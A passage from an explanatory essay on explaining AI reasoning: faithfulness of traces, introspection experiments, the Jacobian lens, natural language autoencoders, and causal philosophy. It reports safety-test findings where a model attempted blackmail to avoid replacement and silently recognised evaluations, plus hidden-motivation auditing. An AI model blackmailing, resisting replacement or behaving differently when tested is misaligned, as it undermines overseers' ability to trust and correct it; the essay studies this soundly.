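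They measure how much adding a step changes the probability of the final answer. Unlike the divergence in *Thought Anchors*, this measure distinguishes steps towards that answer from steps away from it and is unaffected by shifts among irrelevant answers. They call a step consequential if it changes the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps in the traces they used to test observers met this standard.

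The observers were other language models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best of them did better than chance, but reached only about a ninth of the score that measurement noise allowed. Training models for the task helped with traces that ended in a wrong answer, where they reached about half the attainable score, but they reached only 10% to 20% of it on traces that ended in a right answer. Most of the traces came from a very small model with its thinking mode off, and the study did not test human readers or the largest models, which may do better. An observer's account of which doubt kept the insurer's assistant going still needs to be checked by replacing the sentence that expresses the doubt.

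Du and colleagues also combined their measure with a hint test on 100 moral dilemmas. Without a cue, 58% of traces contained at least one step that affected the answer. With a cue that suggested an answer, the share fell to 15%, because the answer was usually settled before the reasoning began. A trace could therefore mention the cue even though none of its steps affected the answer.

### The case against self-explanation

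Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's later account of its output is never an explanation in the sense that matters for understanding the model. The argument has four premises:

1. An explanation of this kind must reflect the process that produced the output, such as the training data, weights or activations involved.
2. When someone asks for an explanation, the model produces it by predicting tokens again, as it would produce any other text.
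3. While doing so, the model has no access to information about the process that produced the original output.
4. Without that access, its account can't reflect the process, accurately or otherwise.

Sarkar concludes that the reasons a model gives only look like explanations, and calls them "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe. On this view, asking for the answer and the explanation in the same prompt makes no difference, because the model still produces both by predicting tokens.

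A model can have partial access to the process behind its earlier answer, so the fact that it produces its explanation by predicting more tokens doesn't show that the explanation is ungrounded. If the earlier text is still in the conversation, attention can draw on the activations computed for it as well as on the words. If the trace is still there too, the model can cite a doubt that did influence what followed. Whether the model uses this access is a question for experiments. The premise that it has no access is too strong, but Sarkar's argument is stronger when a service has removed the trace, and stronger still when someone pastes an old answer into a new conversation.

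Sarkar also cites studies in which models misdescribed the basis of their output. These studies better support a more modest conclusion, that models' accounts are unreliable. The paper includes a well-known legal case in which lawyers asked ChatGPT whether cases it had invented were real, and it answered that they were. This is a different problem, because the false claim was about the world rather than about how the model had produced its text.

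### What if the question asks for a justification?

One reply is that people who ask "why?" rarely want a causal record. A manager who asks an employee why she spent an hour on a claim wants to know whether the hour was worthwhile, not what her neurons were doing. Sarkar accepts much of this, noting that human explanations seldom describe low-level mechanisms and that users mostly need help deciding whether an output is right. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula, for instance, needs to know how the formula works more than how the model produced it.

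A justification can show that a question was worth dwelling on, no matter where the justification comes from. If the assistant points out that the surnames differ, the insurer can look at the form and judge whether that was worth checking. The insurer could do the same if a colleague or a different model had pointed it out.

But anyone who gives this reply concedes that the justification is not evidence of what caused the dwelling. That is a larger concession than it seems, because people usually expect a justification to be the operative reason as well. If the employee had really spent the hour avoiding another task, her manager would call her remark about surnames a rationalisation, however sensible it was. An operative reason also supports the prediction that the behaviour would have been different without it. An insurer that mistakes a mere justification for an operative reason may correct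 the surname on every form and find that the assistant still writes pages about something else.

People also give inaccurate accounts of themselves. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when they explained their choice. Such errors are a reason to test human self-reports as well, but they don't make a model's self-reports more reliable.

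### Experiments on introspection

The strongest evidence for some introspection comes from experiments that change a model's internal state and then ask the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added a direction representing a concept to a model's activations, then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It could do so before it had written anything related to the concept, so it wasn't just inferring the concept from its own text.

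Lindsey also inserted an out-of-place word into a model's response and asked whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey had added the matching concept to its earlier activations, the model was more likely to say it had intended the word. Its account therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as real introspection would require. But the added concept also made the model more likely to give a false account, since Lindsey had inserted the word.

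Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied something closer to reasons: the weights a model gives to different features when it makes a choice. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices, such as between apartments, using randomly chosen weights. The training examples contained only choices, but the models could later report the weights with some accuracy, and practice at reporting improved their accuracy on other decisions. This suggests that a model can learn to describe which considerations affect its choices. It is less clear that models can do the same for habits from ordinary training, where researchers have no known weights to check the reports against.

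Other experiments count against introspection. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald tested 21 open models on grammar and found no evidence that a model's stated judgements matched its own internal probabilities better than they matched a very similar model's.

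An accurate self-report doesn't always require introspection. Young cites research by Kadavath and colleagues in which models could predict whether they would answer a question correctly. A model could do this by recognising which questions are hard, as an outside observer might. The evidence supports a narrow and unreliable ability to introspect in models from 2024 and 2025, and no model in these experiments was asked why it had reasoned for so long.

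### How far to rely on a trace now

A consideration that appears in a trace is a useful lead, but its absence is much weaker evidence. Even models that usually acknowledge hints omit some, and a trace might also omit a suspicion that the model is being tested. The reliability of a trace also depends on the task. Du and colleagues cite earlier work finding that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to perform well. In their own tests, nearly all responses to the hardest mathematics problems contained a consequential step, while fewer responses to easy problems did. This makes dwelling harder to study, because operators are most likely to ask about long reasoning on questions that seemed easy.

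More reasoning doesn't reliably improve the record. In the tests by Gema and colleagues, higher effort settings reduced unrecorded use of preferences in both sizes of gpt-oss but made little difference in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Newer models may also be harder to read. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Monitorability is how well someone who reads a trace can detect features of the model's behaviour. It differs from faithfulness, because a trace can show what a model is doing without accurately explaining why. The decrease therefore doesn't establish that the reasons in Astra's traces are false, but an operator can't assume a newer model's traces will be as informative as its predecessor's. When the insurer's provider changes the model, the insurer should repeat its test with the contradictory instructions before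 relying on the new traces.

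## Unspoken thoughts read from inside the model

If a trace leaves out what a model was considering, a developer can look for it in the activations. In 2026, Anthropic researchers published two methods for turning activations into words. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single words, and a natural language autoencoder produces a few short passages. Most operators would need the developer to run either method.

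### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the lens as a way to find concepts that a model is in a position to mention, whether or not it does. A small change to the activations for one token alters the final layer's activations for that token and later ones, and these determine what the model writes. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how much each final activation changes for a small change in each earlier one. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

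J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the final layer for token t′, which is either t or a later token. The average covers all the prompts and both positions, t and t′. In a single prompt, the Jacobian also reflects how the model uses a concept in that text. Averaging leaves the general tendency of an activation to make the model say a word, now or later.

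To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual last steps:

readout = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ h))

The norm function rescales the result, W_U turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The readout is the most probable tokens. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word across a range of layers was "orange", and "thinking" and "imagery" also ranked highly. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, which mentioned neither fruit nor arithmetic, "nine" appeared in the readout, followed at later layers by "seven".

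A model can therefore keep a subject active without mentioning it in its text, at least when a prompt asks it to. When a prompt told models to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when the prompt told them to think about it, but more often than when the prompt didn't mention it. The insurer's instruction not to raise the ownership of the policy might likewise help keep that question active.

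To look for unprompted dwelling, the developer could apply the lens while the assistant writes about the repair estimate, count how often words such as "owner" or "mismatch" rank near the top, and repeat the count on a claim with matching surnames. The lens can show only concepts that fit in one token, so a particular policy number would probably not appear. It also lists words without grammar, so "owner" and "wrong" could be part of a suspicion about the claimant or of a conclusion that the suspicion was wrong. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few mostly predict the next word.

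### Evidence that models reason with these representations

To test whether the model uses the concepts in a readout, the researchers also swapped one concept for another inside the model. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the readout at intermediate layers although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the answer matching the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

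Swapping the concepts took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers, by about 17% at the median, which suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer, 8, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also built representations of the unspoken concepts without using the lens, and split each into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part contained only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as expected in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the lens directions from changing in response.

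Other behaviour doesn't depend on these directions. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readouts for all these tasks. A developer who found "fraud" in the claims assistant's readout would therefore have to remove or swap it before concluding that "fraud" had prolonged the reasoning.

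Silent reasoning may also matter less when a model writes out its steps. When researchers removed the most active lens directions, accuracy fell to almost zero on questions with an unspoken step. On school mathematics problems, the same removal did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

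The method has some outside support. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) mentions that Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, reproduced the readout but not the swap. It applied the lens to a small Gemma model with a similar prompt about an animal that spins webs, and "spiders" ranked first in three middle layers.

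### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words can't express a full thought, such as that the policy may belong to someone else. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to write descriptions instead. An autoencoder of this kind has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations for one token at one layer, inserted where a word would normally go, and writes a description of them. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training reduces the reconstruction loss:

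L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original list of activations, z is the verbaliser's description and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The double bars and the square denote the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the original and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns through reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

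The researchers report performance as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from guessing the average every time. If that error were 0.80 and the autoencoder's were 0.24, the fraction would be 1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.7. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. To make them readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a piece of text, and first trained both parts on its summaries. A penalty then kept the verbaliser close to that style. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. When a description refers to a suspicion or a plan, the wording may therefore come partly from another model's guesses.

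The researchers edited the descriptions to test whether they were related to behaviour. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit-related words to suit a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

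Because the edited description contained "mouse", the steering might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but even numbers earned a reward according to the system prompt, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. Odd numbers became more common than when they steered in a random direction. However, the model's original preference for even numbers was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

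The method also requires a lot of computation. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of the insurer's 3,000-token trace would take about 1.5 million tokens. In practice, researchers describe only selected tokens.

### False details in the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has read. In the couplet case, one included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. Another, describing a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage had not mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they were about the general theme rather than details, or if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the company reads the descriptions for themes and tries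 to corroborate what it finds by other methods.

A good reconstruction score is weak evidence that a particular claim is true. Removing true claims from the descriptions harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitoring model could pick out the true description of an activation. The model picked the true description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one, two or four false claims, it picked the true one only 56% to 64% of the time (chance is 50%).

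In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this weakness is built into the method. A description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. In the same way, "the house where the baker lives" can lead a visitor to the right door after the baker has moved out, if the neighbours still use the phrase.

Further training does not reliably solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that confabulation grew in three families of open models, and proposed a training method that slows the growth. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the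 method to reduce false claims and let the verbaliser use several layers and token positions. They found that longer training can make autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks, though every score improved early on.

A claim that the model suspects something is harder to check than a claim about its input, because anyone can read the input but no text records the suspicion.

### Does the model suspect a test?

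Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this difficulty when they studied evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

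To measure awareness of being tested, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a transcript as aware if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any description. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark. In real conversations on claude.ai, the rate was below 1%. Two of 50 real coding sessions also counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

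These rates measure whether a suspicion appeared at all, which is less than dwelling. If references to a test were scattered independently, with probability p in each description, the share of transcripts that counted would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

A share of 26% requires a p of only about 0.6%, so most of the transcripts that counted could contain a single passing reference. To show that the model dwelt on the question, the researchers would have to count the references in each transcript and compare them with those in a suitable control. The measure can also miss suspicions. In the blackmail test, the model mentioned its suspicion in writing more often than the descriptions revealed it, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the short passage that mentioned it.

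Nobody can observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when that belief should have become more or less likely. One check was the comparison between evaluations and real use. In another, they steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, and the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. They also rewrote prompts to seem more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just analysed a sample. Measured awareness was lower or unchanged on all 11 evaluations, although several differences were within the noise.

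Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. This is a strong objection to the check with rewritten prompts, because removing the exam format makes a prompt both more realistic and less like an exam. The checks show that the measure tracks something that differs between tests and real use, but they can't establish that it is a belief about being tested.

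The Jacobian lens provides a different kind of evidence. In a similar blackmail test, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's readouts before it had written anything. When researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Some of that drop is unsurprising, because the lens finds directions that make a model say particular words. The change in behaviour is more informative, as the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs without the removal and in 13 of 180 with it. Removing a representation of formatting alone would not obviously have this effect. But the researchers compared only runs with and without the removal, so a more general disturbance may have contributed.

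### The model that answered in Russian

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in a foreign language to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one such prompt, from a conversation involving self-harm, that mentioned vodka and received a reply in Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka", an obvious candidate for the trigger, with "champagne". The reply therefore did not depend on that word, although the test did not show which other words might have been responsible.

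The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian, not English. References to Russian appeared at tokens before "vodka", so the word could not have caused them. The champagne test independently shows that something besides "vodka" was involved.

The researchers then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model switched to it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This fits the definition of dwelling, with the other languages as the comparison, even though the model wrote nothing about it. The pattern also makes it unlikely that the verbaliser was mentioning languages at random.

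The persistent state could be a mechanistic cause. But the evidence from the five transcripts comes from the same autoencoder as the original reading, so it is not independent confirmation. The case study also does not report an experiment in which researchers removed the state and the model went back to English.

Because the references were so persistent and began before any plausible cue, the researchers suspected that some fine-tuning examples were faulty, pairing a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language. They later found such examples. These explain the fixation in terms of the model's training history, since a model trained on them could predict the response better if it used faint cues in the English to guess the original language. They are also good independent evidence because anyone with access to the data could inspect them without using the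 autoencoder. Retraining without the faulty examples would test this explanation directly, but the case study reports no such run.

The descriptions also gave a reason for the model's answer in Russian, namely that the model suspected the user was Russian. Neither the champagne test nor the faulty data confirms that the model's internal state was a suspicion about the user.

Readings do not usually lead so directly to a cause. Anthropic tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motivation. An automated auditor with an autoencoder, but without access to the training data, found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors with other tools but no autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time.

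### A mechanism or a reason?

The Russian reading could be called mechanistic because it comes from the model's internal state rather than its answer to a question. That state is located at certain tokens and a certain layer, and researchers could alter it to see what happens. But the description doesn't identify any components or explain how they work together, as a mechanistic explanation in Kästner and Crook's sense would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser a black box. They can't tell which part of an activation led to a given phrase, and they warn that its descriptions could include inferences that go beyond what the activation contains.

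Another of their cases shows how researchers can supply the missing mechanism. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and was using that instead of the tool's result. With that as their hypothesis, the researchers traced the circuit and found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. They report no circuit for the Russian reply.

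The argument for calling the reading reason-giving is based on its content. If the user's first language is Russian, that counts in favour of replying in Russian, and citing it makes the reply understandable in a way that listing active features would not. The belief would be false, but a false belief can still be an operative reason, as with the misread surname in the insurer's case. The faulty data would then be part of that reason's causal history.

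The weakness of this case is that the wording came from the verbaliser. The model's internal state might have been only a forecast that the reply would be in Russian. Training on English prompts with Russian responses would teach a model to make this forecast, whether or not it represented anything about the user. A verbaliser trained on summaries of what a model must be "thinking about" could easily have described the forecast as a suspicion about the user.

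The reading is therefore better treated as evidence that could support either kind of explanation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes whether a description's individual claims are faithful from whether the description matches the model's later computation. Researchers would need evidence on both points before "it suspected the user was Russian" could count as the system's reason.

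Researchers would have to show that the state concerned the user. They could remove it and ask the model other questions whose answers depend on the user's background, such as which country the user probably grew up in. There is a precedent in the experiments with the Jacobian lens, where swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent together, as expected if they all drew on the same representation. If removing the Russian state changed only the language of the reply, the state would be better described as a forecast. Researchers could also study prompts in which an obviously English user asks for a reply in Russian, since these should produce the forecast without the suspicion.

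The state would also have to contribute to the reply. If it does, removing it before the model begins to answer should make English replies more common, while removing an arbitrary direction of the same size should not. In the Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts, but swapping it did not change the language in which the model continued. Replying in Russian might be automatic in the same way, so this test is necessary.

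Finally, a stronger reason should override the supposed one. Suppose the user also asked for replies in English. If the model had been using Russian because it inferred that the user preferred it, it should switch to English, even if the descriptions still referred to a Russian speaker. If it continued in Russian, the state would look more like a trigger for a trained habit than a reason for the reply.

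## Whether one kind of explanation can stand in for another

The Russian replies left open whether a single internal state was a mechanism, a reason or both. How much that matters depends on how someone will use the answer. One explanation can stand in for another when people can use it instead without changing their decision. The insurer can read its assistant's trace but not the weights, so it would save a lot of trouble if the trace could provide both explanations.

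### Are these levels?

People often call different kinds of explanation "levels", as if they formed a stack in which each layer describes the same thing in more detail. The best-known scheme of this sort comes from the vision scientist David Marr, whose *The Philosophy and the Approach* explains it with a supermarket cash register. The top level covers what the register computes and why. The register adds prices because addition has the properties a bill should have, such as a total that doesn't depend on the order of the goods. The middle level covers how the register represents numbers and what procedure it follows, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level covers the wheels or wires that carry out the procedure.

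Marr considered the three levels only loosely connected. Many procedures can do the same sum and many devices can run the same procedure, so some phenomena have an explanation at only one or two levels. The explanation for the afterimage from a light bulb lies mainly in the eye's physical machinery. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Part of the explanation must be a brain network with two stable states, but a full explanation must also include the drawing's two plausible three-dimensional interpretations.

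Language models fit this scheme awkwardly. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that engineers know the hardware, the matrix multiplications and the training objective. These seem to cover all three levels, but nobody can predict many of a model's abilities from them. Mechanistic research looks for the missing part, which is the procedure that training built into the weights. Marr's top level includes a "why", as a reason-giving account does, but his "why" concerns whether a computation suits its task. It could show that checking who owns a policy is sensible for a claims assistant. That is a good reason for the check, but not necessarily the operative one. The scheme also has no place for the training, or for the form that prompted the assistant to check.

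Biologists have a scheme that does include history. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, distinguished four questions. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2019) illustrates them with fever. A biologist can ask how the body detects a reason to raise its temperature and then raises it, how that mechanism develops in an individual, how it evolved, and what advantage it gives. For a model, the mechanism corresponds to the activations and components, development to training, and advantage roughly to what the reward favoured. None of the questions is about the animal's reasons. Textbooks usually arrange the questions in a two-by-two table, but Bergman and Beehner (2021), as described in Boise State University's *Updating Tinbergen*, argue that Tinbergen intended a time scale running from the instant through the lifespan to evolutionary time.

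The philosopher Fred Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause comes before the effect and regularly leads to it, while a structuring cause is what makes the trigger have that effect. Moving a mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. In the insurer's case, the mismatched surnames look like a trigger and the scoring rule like a structuring cause. But a structuring cause can be in the input as well as in training. The insurer's contradictory instructions accompany every claim, and they are why mismatched surnames lead to 3,000 tokens instead of 600.

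Two axes emerge from these comparisons. One is how far back in time the cause lies. The other is whether someone describes it as machinery (tokens, activations, weights) or as content (what a text means, or what the system took to be true). The insurer's case could fill every cell:

| When the cause acted | As machinery | As content |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Weight updates that followed high scores | The model earned more for catching discrepancies |
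| In the input | Tokens that spell two surnames | The names on two documents disagree |
| During the reasoning | An active feature that makes another check more probable | The system took the policy to be someone else's, and a wrong payment to be serious |

Mechanistic causes and reason-giving accounts are both in the bottom row, so they may be two descriptions of the same event. Strictly speaking, only these two differ in level. Contextual triggers and training-history causes are earlier links in the chain, and each can be described in terms of either mechanisms or reasons. Replacing one link with another raises different problems from redescribing the same link.

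### The argument for completeness

The most ambitious claim about substitution is that a complete mechanistic account would make every other kind of explanation unnecessary. The argument is:

1. The weights, the input and the random seed fix the output. (The input here includes the settings, and the seed is the number from which the software generates its random choices.)
2. A full mechanistic account describes how these three produce every token.
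3. Training can affect the output only through the weights, and a trigger only through the input. A reason can affect it only if some internal state carries that reason.
4. An explanation that covers every route to the output needs no addition.

So a full mechanistic account could stand in for any other explanation of the dwelling.

The claim about the seed is true as long as the hardware does its arithmetic in the same order each time. Otherwise, rounding errors can change which token is chosen when the choice is close. The second premise is true by the definition of "full". The third is hard to deny, since a scoring rule from last spring can lengthen today's trace only through its effect on the weights.

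The weak premise is that covering every route is enough. Someone who downloads an open model has its weights and can compute its output exactly by running it with a chosen input and seed, but may still have no idea why the model dwells on policy numbers. Computing an output is much easier than explaining it, so the argument can't rely on determinism alone and has to rest on the description in the second premise.

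### What the weights screen off

For training history, the argument has a precise form. Let Y be the output, W the weights, X the input, S the seed and T the training history. Then

P(Y | W, X, S, T) = P(Y | W, X, S)

W, X and S together determine Y, so anyone who knows all three can assign each possible output a probability of 0 or 1, and learning T can't change those probabilities. Statisticians say that W screens off T from Y, given X and S.

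The training history is still informative to someone who doesn't have the weights. Suppose 90% of the models a developer trains with the scoring rule dwell on mismatched surnames, compared with 10% of those it trains without the rule. An insurer that thinks the two kinds of training are equally likely should expect a new model to dwell on them with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Learning that the developer used the rule raises this to 0.9. That information would be redundant only if the insurer computed the model's output.

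The equation doesn't rule out training as a cause either. The philosopher Stephen Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, notes that nobody thinks beliefs and desires do nothing just because later events screen them off. Borrowing an argument from Bertrand Russell, he points out that if being screened off disqualified a cause, only causes simultaneous with their effects would remain, because every earlier cause works through something in between that screens it off. The weights would be disqualified too, since they add no information about which token the software will pick once the seed and the final next-token probabilities are known.

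Yablo also considers a rule that a real cause must screen off all its rivals and be screened off by none. He calls this "superproportionality" and estimates how often no candidate would survive it. If any candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other, and these chances are independent, the probability that all n candidates fail is

(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ

It is 56% with two candidates and 94% with four. The independence assumption is crude, but the result is a good reason to distrust any demand to choose a single explanation.

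The equation also holds W fixed, which is exactly what retraining would change. A developer that is thinking of dropping the scoring rule needs

P(Y | X, S, do(T = t′))

where "do" means that the developer sets the training history to t′ and doesn't merely learn what it was. To work this out, it would have to know which weights the altered training would produce. A full account of the present weights doesn't contain that information.

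### Too much detail, or the wrong contrast

Nobody can yet give a full mechanistic account of a large model. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, explains that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and that practical considerations and people's interests determine where a description stops. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, says that someone could in principle cite the entire history behind an output, including the model, its training and all the data, but that this would not be an explanation because nobody could grasp it. People who explain a model must therefore leave things out, and must often simplify in ways that are not strictly true.

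A complete account of the mechanism could in principle explain the output, even if people can't follow it. But to make the account one that people can follow, someone has to choose which of several billion numbers to leave out, and they can't do that without knowing what question the account should answer.

Contrasts cause trouble even for an ideal account. Räz concedes that a complete description of what a model computes entails the answer to every question about alternative inputs, so the insurer could use it to find out what would have happened with consistent instructions. But Räz argues that contrasts can also concern models and data. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision from a model might ask which small change to the application would have reversed it, or why the organisation used that model at all.

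The insurer wants to know why the new model dwells when last month's model didn't. A full account of the new model's 3,000-token run wouldn't explain this. The insurer would also need an account of the old model, and even a list of every weight that differed between the two wouldn't identify what in the training caused the differences.

### When a less detailed cause fits better

Reasons may still be relevant to an outcome even if the machinery guarantees it. The claim that the machinery makes them irrelevant relies on what Yablo calls the exclusion principle, which says that anything distinct from the factors that guarantee an outcome is irrelevant to it. Yablo replies that a less specific state needn't be distinct in the required sense. If a pigeon has learned to peck at red, round patches, a patch's being red and round is enough to make it peck. The redness is still relevant, since being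 red is part of being red and round.

Yablo develops this into a requirement that causes be proportional to their effects. On his definition, one candidate cause, x, screens off another, y, if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. A cause is proportional if none of its parts screens it off and it screens off anything it is part of. *Proportionality* (2021), by the philosopher of science James Woodward, illustrates the idea with Sophie, a pigeon that pecks only at red targets and is shown pecking at a scarlet one. "The scarlet colour caused it" is too narrow, because she would also have pecked at a crimson target, and "its having a colour caused it" is too broad, because she would not have pecked at a blue one.

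Suppose the surnames on the insurer's documents were Marsh and March, and any other mismatched pair of surnames would also have produced 3,000 tokens, but mismatched dates would not. Then "the surnames differed" is about the right explanation. "One document had Marsh and the other had March" is too narrow, and "something didn't match" is too broad. Similarly, if slightly different activations inside the model would have led to the same checks as long as they represented a mismatch, a list of the exact values includes a lot of detail that made no difference. "The system took the surnames to differ" may then explain the dwelling better than the list does.

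Shapiro and Sober (2012) argue against the view that a causal claim must be proportional to be true. Suppose X = 3 and X = 22 both lead to Y = 6, and X was in fact 3. That value wasn't necessary for Y = 6, but it still seems wrong to deny that it was the cause. Woodward agrees and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. He distinguishes claims that are false because they assert a dependence that doesn't exist from claims that omit a dependence that does. On this view, the list of activations is a true explanation, but it omits the fact that many other lists would have had the same effect.

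Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that criteria like these recommend explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are almost vacuous. A vacuous explanation is easy to construct for the insurer. "The assistant was in a state that makes it dwell" fits every case of dwelling and nothing else, but it is useless. Proportionality can help only with candidates that researchers can identify and alter separately from the dwelling itself.

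A reason may also not relate to its machinery as red relates to scarlet, which is a specific form of red. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues that mental and physical states don't meet the conditions for that relation. One condition is that a property can't be a specific form of more than one general property. The same problem seems to arise for models, since the activations for one token usually represent several things at once.

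The insurer doesn't need an answer to this. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, uses a weaker idea, conditional irrelevance, which *Autonomy generalised* develops further. Low-level details matter in general, but some make no further difference once the higher-level facts are given. A developer could test this by holding a feature for mismatched surnames at a fixed strength, varying the other activations within their normal range, and counting the tokens about the policy number. If the count barely changed, the higher-level description would be enough to predict it. Such independence can be partial, since the count might not depend on how the model represents the spelling of the surnames but still depend on whatever makes it slow to stop reasoning.

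### Three thought experiments

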